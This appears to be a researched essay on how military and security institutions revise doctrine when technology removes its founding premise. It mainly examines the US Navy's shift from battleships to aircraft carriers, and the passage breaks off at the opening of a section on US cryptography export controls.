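# How security institutions revise doctrine once technology removes its founding premise

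## What is a doctrine's founding premise, and how can one tell that technology has removed it?

A security doctrine is an institution's settled view of how its means will achieve its security ends. Navies, armies, intelligence agencies and nuclear planners rely on such views when they draw up plans, spend money and train people. These views depend on beliefs about what technology allows, which changes over time. Historians have traced the consequences of such changes back to the age of knights, and they usually complain that institutions adapt too slowly. The American naval officer Alfred Thayer Mahan made a classic version of this complaint in the late nineteenth century. He argued that a new weapon needs the energy of only one or two people, while a new way of fighting has to overcome the inertia of a whole conservative profession.

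The complaint is often right, but testing it in a particular case requires knowing what the doctrine assumed, when that assumption stopped being true, and what the people in charge could have seen at the time.

### Doctrine and the premise beneath it

Armed forces use the word "doctrine" narrowly. In *Technology and Military Doctrine*, the historian and US Air Force reserve general I. B. Holley (2004) defines it as what is officially approved to be taught about how to carry out a military task. Doctrine in this sense concerns only the means of reaching ends that strategy has selected. Political scientists usually mean something broader. In *The Sources of Military Doctrine*, Posen treats doctrine as part of grand strategy, which is the whole collection of military, economic and political means by which a state seeks security. He asks whether each doctrine is offensive, defensive or deterrent,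 how well it ties military resources to political aims, and how much innovation it contains. The broader sense is more useful here because it also covers institutions without field manuals, such as an intelligence agency that tries to keep good codes out of foreign hands.

Holley's narrower account explains how the problem starts. Holley defines doctrine as a generalisation from recorded experience about what has usually worked best. That experience comes from using particular weapons against particular enemies, so the doctrine depends on those conditions whether or not anyone writes them down. Holley treats nuclear weapons as an exception because almost nobody has any experience of using them, so doctrine for them has to rely on extrapolation.

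A doctrine's founding premise is the factual assumption about technology without which its reasoning does not go through. Planners at RAND, an American research institute that advises the armed forces, arrived at a close relative of the idea while working for the US Army. Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993), in *Assumption-Based Planning*, call an assumption important if its negation would lead to significant changes in an organisation's plans. The test works just as well on doctrines, and the three main cases in this history each have a premise that one can state in a sentence:

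- Battleship navies assumed that big guns decide sea battles.
- The US government, in controlling exports of cryptography (the technology of codes), assumed that strong cryptography has few makers, all of whom it could license.
- Planners of counterforce, which means aiming nuclear weapons at the enemy's own forces, assumed that a first strike could disarm the enemy enough to limit the damage of a nuclear war.

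If any of these premises is false, the doctrine that depends on it stops making sense. If anyone with a computer can write strong encryption software, licensing a handful of firms will not keep it from foreign governments. If enough enemy missiles survive a first strike to wreck the attacker's cities, striking first does little to limit the damage.

Premises like these are hard to find while the doctrine is working, though easy to state afterwards. Holley quotes an army officer, Vardell Nesmith, who observed that tradition preserves the part of doctrine that practitioners find too obvious to write down. Dewar's later book, also called *Assumption-Based Planning*, describes how an organisation first states its assumptions, then buries them in standard procedures, and finally treats them as beyond challenge because everyone shares them. In 1987 Dewar's team found such an assumption in a proposed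 US doctrine, whose drafters took for granted that the United States would keep its lead in sophisticated long-range weapons. The assumption was reasonable and later became safer, but nobody had written it down. Once someone did, the drafters revised the text to address the importance of keeping the lead.

A doctrine can also outlive its premise without anyone being stupid. Fay (2016), in *Exploring the Politics of Military Doctrine*, summarises a later essay in which Posen argues that armed forces adopt doctrine to reduce uncertainty, because they rarely get realistic practice and their work is to destroy another organisation that is trying to destroy them. A doctrine signals readiness to allies and adversaries, shows civilians what resources the force needs, gives commanders a common framework, and gives members a reason to serve. None of these functions depends directly on whether the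 technological premise is still true. A navy can keep using an obsolete theory of battle to win budgets and hold its officers together, at least until it has to fight.

### Words, spending and plans

Declared policy is what officials say the doctrine is. The operational plan is what they have organized and instructed forces or agencies to do. Spending determines which plans will be possible some years later. The three can change years apart, in any order.

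Holley's example of American bombers shows that an institution can teach a doctrine without paying for the equipment it calls for. In the 1930s the US Army Air Corps taught that most enemy fighters would attack a bomber from behind, within a cone of 30 degrees around the tail. Yet none of the bombers it deployed before war broke out in Europe had tail guns. In 1934 a congressman pointed out that Britain's Royal Air Force already had some 200 aircraft with tail guns, and learned that the Air Corps was not even considering experiments with them. Engineers hurriedly put two heavy machine guns in the tail of the B-17 only after British reports from the war.

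In Vietnam, the US Air Force's daily orders contradicted its manuals. The manuals were full of advice about surprise and deception, but headquarters sent aircraft along the same routes at the same hours every day and left their radio call signs unchanged for months, and losses soared. In the British cavalry, the manual lagged behind the orders. Lord Roberts, the army's commander in chief, directed the cavalry to give up the lance and prepare to fight on foot, but the 1907 cavalry manual still said that the rifle could not replace the speed of the horse and "the terror of cold steel".

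Judging these institutions by what they publish would give the wrong answer about all of them, and in two cases the answer would be too favorable. Nuclear planning calls for even more caution, because governments keep the plans secret and choose their public statements partly for an adversary to hear.

### Dating a lag

Doctrinal lag is the time between good evidence that a premise has failed and a change in what the institution does. Measuring it takes three dates. Call them the failure date, when technology made the premise false; the notice date, when the institution could reasonably have known; and the change date, when practice changed. Then

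lag = change date − notice date.

The time between the failure date and the notice date does not count against the institution, though it may be just as dangerous. The lag is negative if an institution acts before the evidence is in.

In Holley's account, a British division had 24 machine guns, two to a battalion, in both 1899 and 1914, and more than 500 by the end of 1918. The end point is fairly clear, but any judgment of how quickly the army adapted depends heavily on the starting date chosen.

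| Evidence that might count as notice | Year | Years to 1918 |
|---|---|---|
| The US chief of ordnance predicts that the gun will be prominent in every contest | 1885 | 33 |
| British observers report its deadly effect in the Russo-Japanese War | 1905 | 13 |
| The army meets it on the Western Front | 1914 | 4 |

The most defensible date from which to measure the British army's delay in adopting the machine gun is 1905, because by then its own observers had seen the gun work in battle. In 1885 the gun was still experimental, and the prediction about it came from a foreign official. Measured from 1885, the army ignored the gun for a generation, while measured from 1914 its response looks almost fast, since it multiplied its machine guns twentyfold in four years of war. Measuring from 1905 to 1918 gives a long lag of thirteen years. Holley adds that Britain was spending enough on other weapons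 in those years to rule out poverty as the explanation. As late as 1915, one British commander was calling the machine gun "a much over-rated weapon".

The date of a doctrinal change also depends on whether one measures declared policy or practice. British field regulations of 1924 still described the rifle and bayonet as the infantryman's chief weapons. By that measure, declared policy had not changed six years after the First World War, although practice had changed greatly.

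Of the three dates, the date of notice is the most open to argument, and institutions sometimes tamper with it. Holley retells a story from a British fleet exercise before King George V, in which a radio-controlled aircraft flew at 80 miles an hour against the ships' anti-aircraft guns. The gunners shot so badly that the controller deliberately crashed the aircraft into the sea so the king would not see it pass through the fleet unharmed. It would be odd to let a navy claim ignorance because of such a test, so what an institution "could reasonably have known" has to include what an honest trial would have revealed.

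Historians can disagree about when a premise failed even with all the records open. Naval History and Heritage Command's *Midway Sheer Luck or Better Doctrine* treats the battle of Midway, in June 1942, as the final phase of the aircraft carrier's displacement of the battleship. The Diplomat's *Rethinking the Technological Story of the Pacific Theater* (2020) reports the historian James FitzSimonds's argument that carrier aircraft could not reliably sink or even damage battleships at sea. In his account, they sank few battleships on their own, and only in 1944 and 1945, when the American advantage was enormous. FitzSimonds may understate the effect of carriers, since a battleship that has to stay out of aircraft range loses much of its value even if it is never sunk. Still, a disagreement of two years or more about when carriers displaced battleships makes any precise figure for the navies'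 lag in revising doctrine seem doubtful.

### The trouble with hindsight

New weapons tend to fail when people first try them, and Holley thinks this is often because they are new. The mechanism breaks, the crews have not practised, and observers become prejudiced against something that would have worked five years later. The US Army's Ordnance Department tested breech-loading guns, which a soldier loads from the rear, between 1842 and 1845, and dropped them after extremely discouraging results. Its chief also predicted that Samuel Colt's repeating arms would be forgotten.

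Rejecting guns that did badly in trials was reasonable, even if it now looks comical. The department's mistake was to reject the whole principle of breech loading because particular guns had failed. By 1851 a later chief had seen the difference, reporting that the advantages were real but that no one had yet obtained them without losing simplicity and durability. From about then, the department knew that the obstacle was workmanship, which improves. When the Civil War ended in 1865, it still had in store more than a million obsolete muzzle-loading muskets that it had never issued.

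Armies accused of lagging have sometimes considered a weapon and rejected it for good reason. Vannevar Bush, who ran the US government's wartime science office, blamed military stubbornness for the English crusaders' failure to copy the Saracens' composite bow, which outranged their own. Holley pointed out that the Saracen bow shot lighter arrows that would not pierce English armour, became worthless in the damp, and suited mounted raiders, whereas English archers mostly fought on the defensive.

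Some expected revolutions never came. After German dive-bombers appeared in Poland and France, British and American officials rushed to order their own. Holley suggests they were impressed by newsreels of aircraft screaming down on tanks. One British tank commander said that German artillery had given him far more trouble than the dive-bombers. By the middle of 1942 the British had concluded that dive-bombing was much less effective than they had thought, just as the US Army Air Forces were proudly reporting how many dive-bombers they had deployed. By revising too early, both countries wasted money and got other kinds of aircraft later than they could have. Histories of military conservatism seldom count such cases, and if a sample includes only weapons that succeeded, every sceptic in it will look wrong.

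The aircraft carrier belongs in a fairer sample. Military Strategy Magazine's *War on the Waves* calls its rise "anything but automatic", since it depended on wartime improvisation and arguments about doctrine as much as on aircraft. An admiral who doubted the carrier in 1930 was judging it before it had taken the form that later succeeded.

One partial remedy is to decide in advance what would count as failure. Dewar and colleagues recommend "signposts", events or thresholds that clearly indicate that an assumption is becoming vulnerable. They admit that it is hard to choose signs that are unambiguous and that an adversary cannot fake, and that nothing done in the short term can prove that a planning method works. But writing down a signpost beforehand at least makes it possible to date the warning without relying on hindsight.

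### Gone, or only weaker

Technology seldom removes a premise everywhere at once. Cavalry is the clearest case in Holley's essays. By the end of the Napoleonic wars, horsemen had four tasks: the massed charge, scouting, screening the army's flanks, and raiding far behind enemy lines. All four depended on a horse's speed, about three times that of a foot soldier, and to varying degrees on the musket's short range and slow fire. Rifles with ranges of up to a thousand yards destroyed the case for the charge but did much less to weaken the case for raiding. In the American Civil War, General James Wilson led 14,000 horsemen with repeating rifles across Alabama, wrecking railways and arsenals. On the few occasions when they could not avoid the enemy, they fought on foot. As late as the First World War, cavalry proved useful in Palestine, but on the Western Front whole divisions consumed fodder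 while waiting for a breakthrough that never came.

A premise is gone when the doctrine's reasoning fails under all the conditions the institution can expect to meet, and weakened when the reasoning still holds against some enemies, in some places, or for some of the original tasks. The difference affects which of four broad responses is sensible.

An institution whose doctrine has lost its founding premise can replace the doctrine, as the US Army eventually did when it gave up horse cavalry in 1946. It can limit the doctrine to conditions where the premise still holds, which is roughly what Roberts wanted for the British cavalry, keeping the horse for movement and the rifle for fighting. Or it can pursue the same aim by other means. American air commanders had built their bombing doctrine on the assumption that bombers could outrun or outshoot fighters without an escort. When combat proved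 otherwise, they kept the bombing campaign and found fighters with the range to protect it, though massive, sustained raids on the German heartland had to wait until late 1943.

The last response is to change only the words. Major General J. K. Herr, the US Army's chief of cavalry in the late 1930s, favoured creating mechanised cavalry as long as no existing horse units were converted to form it, and two horse divisions still took part in the army's 1940 manoeuvres. A similar response is to change only the equipment. Fay reports that the strategist Antulio Echevarria argued that the US military of the 1990s put information technology into every type of hardware while keeping its Cold War doctrine.

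Narrowing a doctrine is a reasonable response when technology has weakened its premise, but a poor one when technology has removed the premise. Rewording the doctrine alone is not enough in either case, and the lag in revising it lasts until the institution acts differently.

Dewar and colleagues add that, before a premise fails, an institution can hedge by preparing for the failure or take what they call shaping actions to try to keep the premise true. Shaping makes it harder to tell when a premise failed. A government that licenses the makers of cryptography is partly defending the scarcity its policy assumes, so the policy's apparent success for a time is weak evidence that the scarcity would have lasted without licensing.

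## Did navies keep the battleship at the centre of the fleet for too long?

Between the world wars every major navy organised its fleet around battleships, and during the Second World War aircraft carriers took their place. Historians have often used this change as their main example of military conservatism. Whether that criticism is fair depends on when carriers became able to do the battleship's work and how much of this admirals could have known beforehand.

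### Why the battle line made sense

In 1918 the battleship was the capital ship, the most powerful type of warship and the one around which a fleet was organised. Battleships fought in a line, one behind another, because their heavy guns stood along the middle of the deck and could all fire together only to the side. In this formation no ship blocked another's fire. Cruisers supported the line by looking for the enemy, and destroyers by attacking with torpedoes and keeping enemy destroyers away. Mahan had taught that a navy wins control of the sea by concentrating its ships and destroying the enemy's main fleet in battle. American planners applied this to Japan. Their battle fleet would cross the Pacific, survive Japanese attacks on the way, seize bases, defeat the Japanese fleet and then blockade the country.

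The premise that big guns decide sea battles rested on a large difference in firepower between battleships and aircraft. An American battleship with eight 16-inch guns could fire about eight tons of shells in one salvo and reload in under a minute. Most shells missed at long range, but a line of such ships could keep firing for an hour. A torpedo bomber of the 1920s carried one torpedo weighing less than a ton, flew at little more than 100 miles an hour, and needed hours to fly back, rearm and attack again. It rarely flew at night or in bad weather.

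Aircraft at first made battleships more dangerous. Heavy guns could fire so far that no one on the ship could see the shells land, but an observer overhead could radio corrections. An admiral could therefore want plenty of aircraft and still expect guns to decide the battle. Rear Admiral William Moffett, who ran American naval aviation in the 1920s, used this to win support, stressing scouting and spotting when he spoke to Congress. *Incubate Innovation* (Mayer, 2019) reports that some historians think Moffett hid his belief in the carrier as an attacking weapon to avoid alarming the battleship admirals.

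### The peacetime evidence

In July 1921 army and navy aircraft bombed the *Ostfriesland*, a captured German battleship, off the coast of Virginia. Light bombs did little on the first day. On the second, army aircraft under Brigadier General William Mitchell, who wanted an independent air force, dropped 2,000-pound bombs, and the ship sank within about twenty minutes. It had been lying at anchor with no crew to steer, shoot or pump out water, and Mitchell's airmen had not stopped between hits for the inspections that the navy wanted. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Misreading Mahan* calls the test rigged. A board of army and navy officers concluded that the battleship was still the backbone of the fleet, which was a fair conclusion to draw from an attack on an anchored ship with no crew. The publicity had more effect than the test results, and the navy's William Moffett used it to set up the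 Bureau of Aeronautics that year.

Better evidence came from the Fleet Problems, 21 large exercises held between 1923 and 1940 in which one part of the US Navy's fleet fought another, usually without a script. They often involved every carrier and well over half of the battleships, according to Mills's *The Fleet Problem Exercises*, and the planners often gave the weaker force to the side representing the United States. Pilots made more mock air attacks on ships in these exercises than all the combatants of the First World War had made real ones. Between exercises, the Naval War College ran war games, which cost far less and let officers try ideas before taking them to sea.

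Fleet Problem IX, in January 1929, was the first to include the two big new carriers, *Lexington* and *Saratoga*. One force, with *Saratoga*, had to disable the Panama Canal, and the other, with *Lexington*, had to defend it. Naval History and Heritage Command's *Fleet Problem IX* describes how Rear Admiral Joseph Reeves, who commanded the attackers' aircraft, proposed sending *Saratoga* with a single cruiser on a long detour towards the Galápagos Islands, then making a fast run in overnight. Before dawn on 26 January, about 140 miles from the canal, the carrier began launching some 70 aircraft. They reached the locks at about seven and took the defenders completely by surprise. The umpires ruled the locks destroyed and the canal out of use. The defenders shot down none of the attacking aircraft, though several ran short of fuel and had to land and surrender.

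The rest of the exercise went badly for carriers. The day before the raid, *Lexington* was launching a strike against battleships whose position scouts had misreported. The battleships came out of a squall 15 miles away and opened fire on the carrier. They should have sunk it, but the umpires wanted to keep it in the exercise, so they ruled it heavily damaged and cut its speed to 18 knots. After the raid, battleships found *Saratoga* in fog and "sank" it, and then a submarine "sank" it again, but the umpires let it continue too.

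The senior officers drew different lessons. Admiral William Pratt, who had led the attackers, thought the result worth the loss of a carrier. Admiral Henry Wiley, who commanded the whole fleet, gave half of his report to aviation and worried about the danger commanders had put the ships in. Mayer's statement that both men heaped praise on the operation leaves out this worry. The raid gave some support to both views. It showed that a carrier could strike a valuable fixed target from an unexpected direction, but not that aircraft could stop a line of battleships at sea. In two days, enemy gunfire had caught both of the carriers taking part.

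The mock raid on Pearl Harbor came three years later, in February 1932, during Grand Joint Exercise 4, which the army and navy held around Hawaii. Jones (2026), in *Strategic Adaptation Under Fire*, mistakenly places it in Fleet Problem XIII, which took place a month later. Rear Admiral Harry Yarnell left the battleships behind, took *Lexington* and *Saratoga* through bad weather to a point north-east of Oahu, and launched about 150 aircraft before dawn on a Sunday. They caught the airfields by surprise. The umpires nevertheless doubted that carriers could raid Oahu against strong defending aircraft without heavy losses. Jones finds that the official reports on both raids focused on operational shortcomings and contained little about what the raids might mean for strategy.

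By the mid-1930s both the American and the Japanese navies understood that a carrier could do heavy damage but could not withstand a hit. Edwards, in a 2016 article for the *International Journal of Naval History*, describes how two opposing carrier forces would each try to find the other first. The one that succeeded might win undamaged, but if both launched at the same time, both might be sunk. Before radar, a carrier had only a few minutes' warning of an attack.

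Ernest King, who commanded the fleet's carriers in 1939, wrote guidance that year advising against using them for sustained strikes. He stressed their limitations while launching and recovering aircraft, when they had to hold a course into the wind whatever the enemy was doing. King had qualified as a pilot at 48 and later became one of the strongest supporters of carriers, so an attachment to battleships is unlikely to explain his caution.

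Spending also favoured battleships until the war in Europe. In April 1938 the Navy Department planned to replace all its old battleships over nine years. In July 1940, just after the fall of France, Congress authorised 18 new carriers and seven more battleships. The fleet then had 15 battleships and six carriers. The vote came before all the famous air attacks on battleships in harbour and at sea.

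### The war's evidence

On the night of 11 November 1940, 21 British Swordfish, slow biplanes with open cockpits, flew from the carrier *Illustrious* to the Italian naval base at Taranto. They put three battleships out of action, one of them for good, and lost two aircraft. An American naval officer was aboard *Illustrious* as an observer.

On 7 December 1941, six Japanese carriers attacked Pearl Harbor from beyond the horizon with more than 350 aircraft in two waves. They sank or damaged eight battleships and eleven other vessels. The harbour's shallow water helped the Americans return six of the battleships to service. Three days later, Japanese naval bombers from bases in Indochina sank the British battleship *Prince of Wales* and the older battlecruiser *Repulse* off Malaya. The two ships were moving at speed and firing back, but they had no fighter cover. The carrier that the Admiralty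 had meant to send with them had run aground off Jamaica.

The attacks at Pearl Harbor and off Malaya took place under quite different conditions, but The Diplomat points out that the usual story treats the two together as proof that air power had made the battleship obsolete.

| Attack | Target moving? | Target firing back? | Aircraft flew from |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Ostfriesland*, 1921 | No | No | Land |
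| Taranto, 1940 | No | Yes | A carrier |
| Pearl Harbor, 1941 | Nearly all at their moorings | Yes, after a complete surprise | Carriers |
| *Prince of Wales* and *Repulse*, 1941 | Yes | Yes | Land |
| *Musashi*, 1944 | Yes | Yes | Carriers |

Until October 1944, carrier aircraft acting alone had not sunk a battleship that was moving and defending itself. That month, it took more than 200 American aircraft to sink the Japanese *Musashi*. This supports FitzSimonds's doubts about carriers. But a navy planning in 1942 could not wait for that evidence, and Malaya had already shown that a battleship without air cover was in great danger anywhere within reach of torpedo bombers, whether they flew from land or from carriers.

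### From Pearl Harbor to the fast carrier task force

After Pearl Harbor, carriers became the centre of the American Pacific fleet because few other large ships were left, but the navy still had no settled way of using them. In May 1942, at the Coral Sea, two fleets fought for the first time without their ships coming in sight of each other. The Americans sank a light carrier and turned back an invasion of Port Moresby, but lost *Lexington*. A month later, at Midway, they sank four Japanese carriers and lost *Yorktown*. Jones lists problems even in that victory, including poor coordination among the dive-bomber squadrons and too few fighters to protect them.

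The campaign around Guadalcanal was worse. The carriers had to stay close to the island to protect the troops ashore, so they lost the advantage of their speed and were easy to find. Each carrier launched aircraft and directed fighters in its own way. A submarine sank *Wasp* in September, and in October, at the battle of the Santa Cruz Islands, Japanese aircraft sank *Hornet* and badly damaged *Enterprise*. The US Navy had now lost four of the seven carriers it had when it entered the war.

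Opinion had moved faster than practice. By December 1942 an article from the U.S. Naval Institute (1942) declared that the battleship's role as a winner of battles like Jutland, the British and German gunnery engagement of 1916, had "practically vanished", and that the winning navy would be the one that thought in terms of Midway. Yet the officers who had fought at Midway disagreed on whether carriers should sail together. After that battle King forbade formations of several carriers until the navy had more escorts, for fear of losing them all at once. Early in 1943 two admirals who both believed in carriers, Frederick Sherman and DeWitt Ramsey, took turns commanding the two remaining carriers in exercises. Sherman wanted them together for mutual defence and Ramsey wanted them apart for flexibility in attack, and the exercises ended in a draw.

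New equipment helped to settle the argument. Better radar showed the positions of ships and aircraft on a screen, and a transponder in each aircraft identified it as friendly. Radios with four short-range channels let several conversations go on at once. A team in one compartment, the combat information center, combined this information and directed fighters towards incoming raids. Anti-aircraft shells with a new fuse burst when they came near an aircraft, so gunners no longer needed a direct hit. Several carriers together could now put up a stronger defence than one carrier alone.

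As late as the spring of 1943, Jones notes, the navy had no definitive guidance on how to arrange several carriers or manage their fighter patrols. On 10 June the Pacific Fleet issued a new doctrine, PAC-10. Commanders were to gather their carriers inside a common screen of escorts when under attack, and every ship was to use the same basic procedures, so that an admiral could move carriers between groups without retraining them. The fleet left the rules for attack to the staff of John Towers, the navy's most senior career aviator.

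Even then commanders did not always follow the new doctrine. To cover the landings in the Gilbert Islands in November 1943, Admiral Raymond Spruance, who had commanded at Midway but was not an aviator, gave each carrier group a fixed sector to defend. He also ordered the battleship commander to take charge if Japanese surface ships appeared. The captain of the new carrier *Essex* complained in his report that fixed sectors exposed the carriers to attack and gained nothing. Edwards blames the arrangement for needless losses.

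The US Navy completed its shift from battleships to carriers in 1944. In January Marc Mitscher, a career aviator, took over the fast carriers, which became Task Force 58. In his raids, fighters usually cleared the sky at dawn, and bombers then took off in successive waves to keep the target under attack. His battleship commander, Willis Lee, accepted that the main job of battleships was now to shoot down aircraft. That year King also ordered all task force commanders who were not aviators to appoint one as chief of staff. In December the navy abolished the post of commander of battleships in the Pacific.

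Edwards thinks cautious battleship officers held the carriers back to the end, and cites the battle of the Philippine Sea in June 1944. Spruance kept Task Force 58 near the landings it was protecting, and its aircraft sank only one carrier. Edwards undervalues the result, because submarines sank two more and Japan lost hundreds of carrier aircraft whose crews it could never replace. Four months later, near Leyte, Admiral William Halsey did what the aviators had wanted and chased the Japanese carriers, which were a decoy. This left small escort carriers to face Japanese battleships almost alone. The carrier task forces had become the centre of the fleet, and they now also had to protect the rest of it.

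### Was there anything to replace the battleship with?

Hone (2013), in *Replacing Battleships with Aircraft Carriers in the Pacific in World War II*, argues that the US Navy's doctrine at the time of Pearl Harbor did not allow a straightforward substitution of carriers for the lost battleships, and he calls the contrary view a myth. On his account, the navy had no working alternative to the battleship-centred fleet in 1941, and officers had to develop one over the next two years, mostly from their own mistakes. If the alternative had already existed, only prejudice would have kept the navy from using it.

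The record of 1942 and 1943 supports Hone. The new fleet also kept much of the old plan. The carriers of 1944 still crossed the Pacific, seized bases and sought out the Japanese fleet, as the planners of the 1920s had intended, and the principles of the navy's battle doctrine stayed largely the same. Battleships remained in use, and Rountree (2023), in *The Final Countdown?*, argues that American success in the war came from using battleships and carriers together.

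Edwards is less generous. He blames the delay partly on the "Gun Club", the officers who believed in the primacy of the battleship, and partly on weak defences and a shortage of ships. He denies that aviators had much to learn from battle. But he also concedes that the Gun Club was right about the carrier's weak defences, and that new technology was needed to fix them. If so, some of what looks like inertia was a sound objection until around 1943.

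Critics of the battleship also suspect that it took money from carriers. An officer writing for the U.S. Naval Institute (1928) argued that, with a fixed budget, a navy that wanted more aeroplanes had to accept fewer guns. But arms control had already removed much of that choice. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 stopped most battleship construction, and between 1923 and 1941 the US Navy commissioned six carriers and no battleships. Two of the carriers, *Lexington* and *Saratoga*, were begun as battlecruisers, and the treaty allowed the navy to convert them instead of scrapping them. Old battleships still cost money to modernise and run, but Jones quotes Hone's judgement, from another article, that the story of a battle line draining funds from everything else is "an oversimplification".

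There is also a good case that battleships were still useful in 1941. In June 1940 two German battleships sank the British carrier *Glorious* off Norway with gunfire. In May 1941 a British Swordfish torpedo bomber jammed the rudder of the German battleship *Bismarck*, and British battleships destroyed it the next morning. This was how the Royal Navy expected aircraft and guns to work together. Off Guadalcanal in November 1942, with American carriers nearly all sunk or damaged, the battleship *Washington* sank a Japanese battleship at night, when carrier aircraft could do little. Five of the six American battleships in the last gun battle between battleships, near Leyte in 1944, had been at Pearl Harbor during the Japanese attack.

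Midway partly supports the argument that navies kept the battleship at the centre of the fleet for too long. After his aircraft had destroyed the Japanese carriers, Spruance withdrew eastward overnight because he did not want to meet the enemy's heavy ships in the dark. Admiral Yamamoto had several battleships within a few hundred miles, including the largest in the world, but with no air cover left he took them home. By the middle of 1942 battleships could still win a fight at night or in bad weather, but they could no longer cross open sea in daylight against carrier aircraft without carriers of their own. Technology had badly weakened the premise behind the battleship but had not yet removed it everywhere.

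The US Navy changed its written doctrine with PAC-10 in June 1943 and its practice in the first half of 1944. The delay before PAC-10 was more than fourteen years if counted from the Panama raid, but that raid was an attack on canal locks, and the same exercise also gave the sceptics plenty of arguments. Counted from the loss of *Prince of Wales* and *Repulse*, the delay was exactly eighteen months. Taranto seems the fairest starting point, since an American officer was there to see it, and it gives two years and seven months. The navy spent much of that time waiting for ships that Congress had authorised before Taranto.

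A fairer complaint is that the navy had two large, fast carriers from 1927 but still had no agreed way of fighting several carriers together fifteen years later. Its excuse was that exercises with so few carriers usually put one on each side, which gave little practice in combining them. But the 1932 raid had combined them successfully.

### Three navies with similar aircraft

Britain, the United States and Japan all had carriers by the early 1920s and had access to much the same technology for most of the next two decades, but their carrier forces developed very differently.

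Britain began well ahead in carrier aviation. Its carrier *Argus*, which entered service in 1918, had the first flight deck to run a ship's whole length. The first American carrier designs drew on work by Stanley Goodall, a British naval engineer on loan to the US Navy. But in April 1918 Britain had merged its army and navy air services into a new Royal Air Force. For the next two decades the navy owned the carriers and the air force controlled the aircraft. In July 1937 a government minister, Thomas Inskip, decided to return control of the aircraft to the navy, but the handover took until May 1939, less than four months before the war.

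The arrangement left British naval airmen with nobody of their own to argue for better aircraft. Edwards calculates that in 1941 the American navy needed 537 tons of carrier for each attack aircraft, while the British navy needed 1,430. Britain accepted some of that gap when it gave its newest carriers armoured decks to survive land-based bombers in European waters, because the armour left less room for aircraft. Its reliance on the outdated Swordfish torpedo bomber is harder to excuse. The Royal Navy also kept its carriers subordinate to the battle line, whereas Mayer notes that the Americans were willing to let carriers operate on their own. Yet the Royal Navy, with the worst arrangements and the oldest aircraft of the three navies, was the first to cripple a battle fleet from the air.

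The American Bureau of Aeronautics controlled the design and purchase of naval aircraft and built careers for the people who flew them. Before his raid on Panama, Reeves had headed the tactics department at the Naval War College and then commanded *Langley*, the navy's small experimental carrier. He raised the number of aircraft it could carry from 12 to at least 42, against the advice of some of his own aviators. In a 1928 exercise, *Langley* launched 35 aircraft in seven minutes. A 1926 law also required carrier captains to be qualified as pilots or aviation observers, which pushed ambitious officers such as King and Halsey into flight training in middle age.

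These measures produced good aircraft and captains who understood them, but had much less effect on how admirals planned to fight. Edwards counts only two career aviators among the navy's admirals in 1941, and about 47 aviators by the end of 1944. Mayer, who admires the American record, accepts that naval leaders in 1940 wanted a balanced fleet in which neither battleships nor carriers would dominate. This balance proved useful when one type was suddenly out of action.

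Japan became skilled in naval aviation early. Kowner's *Passing the Baton* recounts that Japanese aircraft attacked the German base at Qingdao from the sea in September 1914, and that Japan's *Hōshō* was the first purpose-built carrier that any navy commissioned. While supporting the army in China from 1937, Japanese naval airmen learned to mass their aircraft on one target and to keep carriers together for protection. In 1941 Japan put its carriers under a single command, the First Air Fleet, two years before the United States did anything comparable. Japan entered the Pacific war with better carrier aircraft and more experienced pilots than the United States.

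The weaknesses of Japan's carrier force took longer to show. The Japanese relied on striking first and had no radar to direct their fighters, so they had little else to rely on when they lost the advantage of surprise at Midway. The navy trained a small number of pilots to a very high standard and could not train replacements faster when the war began to kill them. Japan won at Santa Cruz if one counts ships, but it lost more airmen there than at Midway. Meanwhile, American commanders were circulating reports on each battle and rewriting their procedures. In March 1943 King's staff issued two secret bulletins on what had gone wrong the previous autumn. Jones considers this rather late, but Japan had no process that worked as well.

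None of the three navies had given up the battleship by 1941. Japan is the most striking case, because nine days after its carriers wrecked the American battle line it commissioned *Yamato*, the largest battleship ever built. Its leaders still planned for a decisive gunnery battle and expected carriers to prepare the way for it. The independence of naval aviators explains a good deal about how strong each navy's carrier force was and how quickly it improved, but less about when admirals stopped believing in the battle line. Japanese and American aviators both had room to develop their ideas, but neither group had yet persuaded the admirals above them.

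### The battleship announced in 2025

On 22 December 2025 the Trump administration announced a new class of guided-missile battleships. According to *Report to Congress on new Trump-class*, a congressional research paper reprinted by the Australian Naval Institute, they would be the first battleships the US Navy has bought since the Second World War, and larger and more heavily armed than any cruiser or destroyer it has bought since then. The navy currently plans for 15 nuclear-powered ships between 2028 and 2056.

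The cost has grown quickly. The Congressional Budget Office's *The Navy's New Battleship Program* estimates it at about $275 billion for all 15 ships, with about $23 billion for the first. The Committee for Responsible Federal Budget's *CBO Estimates Trump Class Battleships to Cost $275 Billion Over 30 Years* gives the navy's figure for the first ship as $15 billion.

Congress has been reluctant to back the new battleship, with doubts in both parties. The White House asked for $1 billion to start buying parts, and Roll Call's *Bipartisan headwinds buffet $1B ‘anomaly’ for Trump battleship* (2026) describes the response in the summer from the defence committees, all with Republican majorities. The Senate's defence policy bill would authorise none of the money. The House version would authorise it but forbid a contract for the first ship until the navy secretary certifies that its weapons are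 mature enough. House appropriators agreed to provide the money but complained that the navy had not finished the design or a formal analysis of alternatives. Leading House Armed Services Committee Democrats called the programme an "ill-conceived vanity project".

The Democrats' gains in the November 2026 midterm elections hurt the prospects of Trump's battleship, though Trevithick and Altman (2026), in *Did The Blue Wave Just Sink Trump's Battleship?*, note that opposition from both parties had been growing before the vote. In late November the White House was still seeking an exemption for the ship in the next stopgap spending bill, which had a deadline of 11 December, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). Walsh (2026), in *Some of Trump's defense priorities are likely to die*, reports that the ship faces opposition in both the outgoing Congress and the new one.

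The new ship's main weapons would be missiles, so it would not depend on the old premise. It would instead depend on the assumption that putting so many weapons in a single expensive hull is worth the risk of losing it. Sisk (2026), in *China calls Trump battleship ‘easier target’ amid mixed US reception*, reported in January that Chinese critics had challenged this assumption. The navy would have to defend it in the analysis of alternatives that the House appropriators found missing.

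## How did the United States control strong cryptography, and what undid the reasoning behind the controls?

The US government lost control of strong cryptography because people outside the government learned to make it. Cryptography scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it, which makes it a threat to signals intelligence, the interception of other countries' communications. The National Security Agency (NSA) does this work for the United States, so it had a strong interest in keeping good codes scarce.

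### Licensing codes as weapons

After the Second World War, cryptography was almost entirely a military technology. In *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, Diffie and Landau (2005) describe a market in which a few companies made cipher equipment and governments were their best customers. Civilians used little beyond simple voice scramblers. The US government classed all cryptography as munitions, whatever its purpose. The resulting export controls cost little to American companies, which had few foreign customers for cryptography, and were effective because the United States then accounted for just over half of the world's economy.

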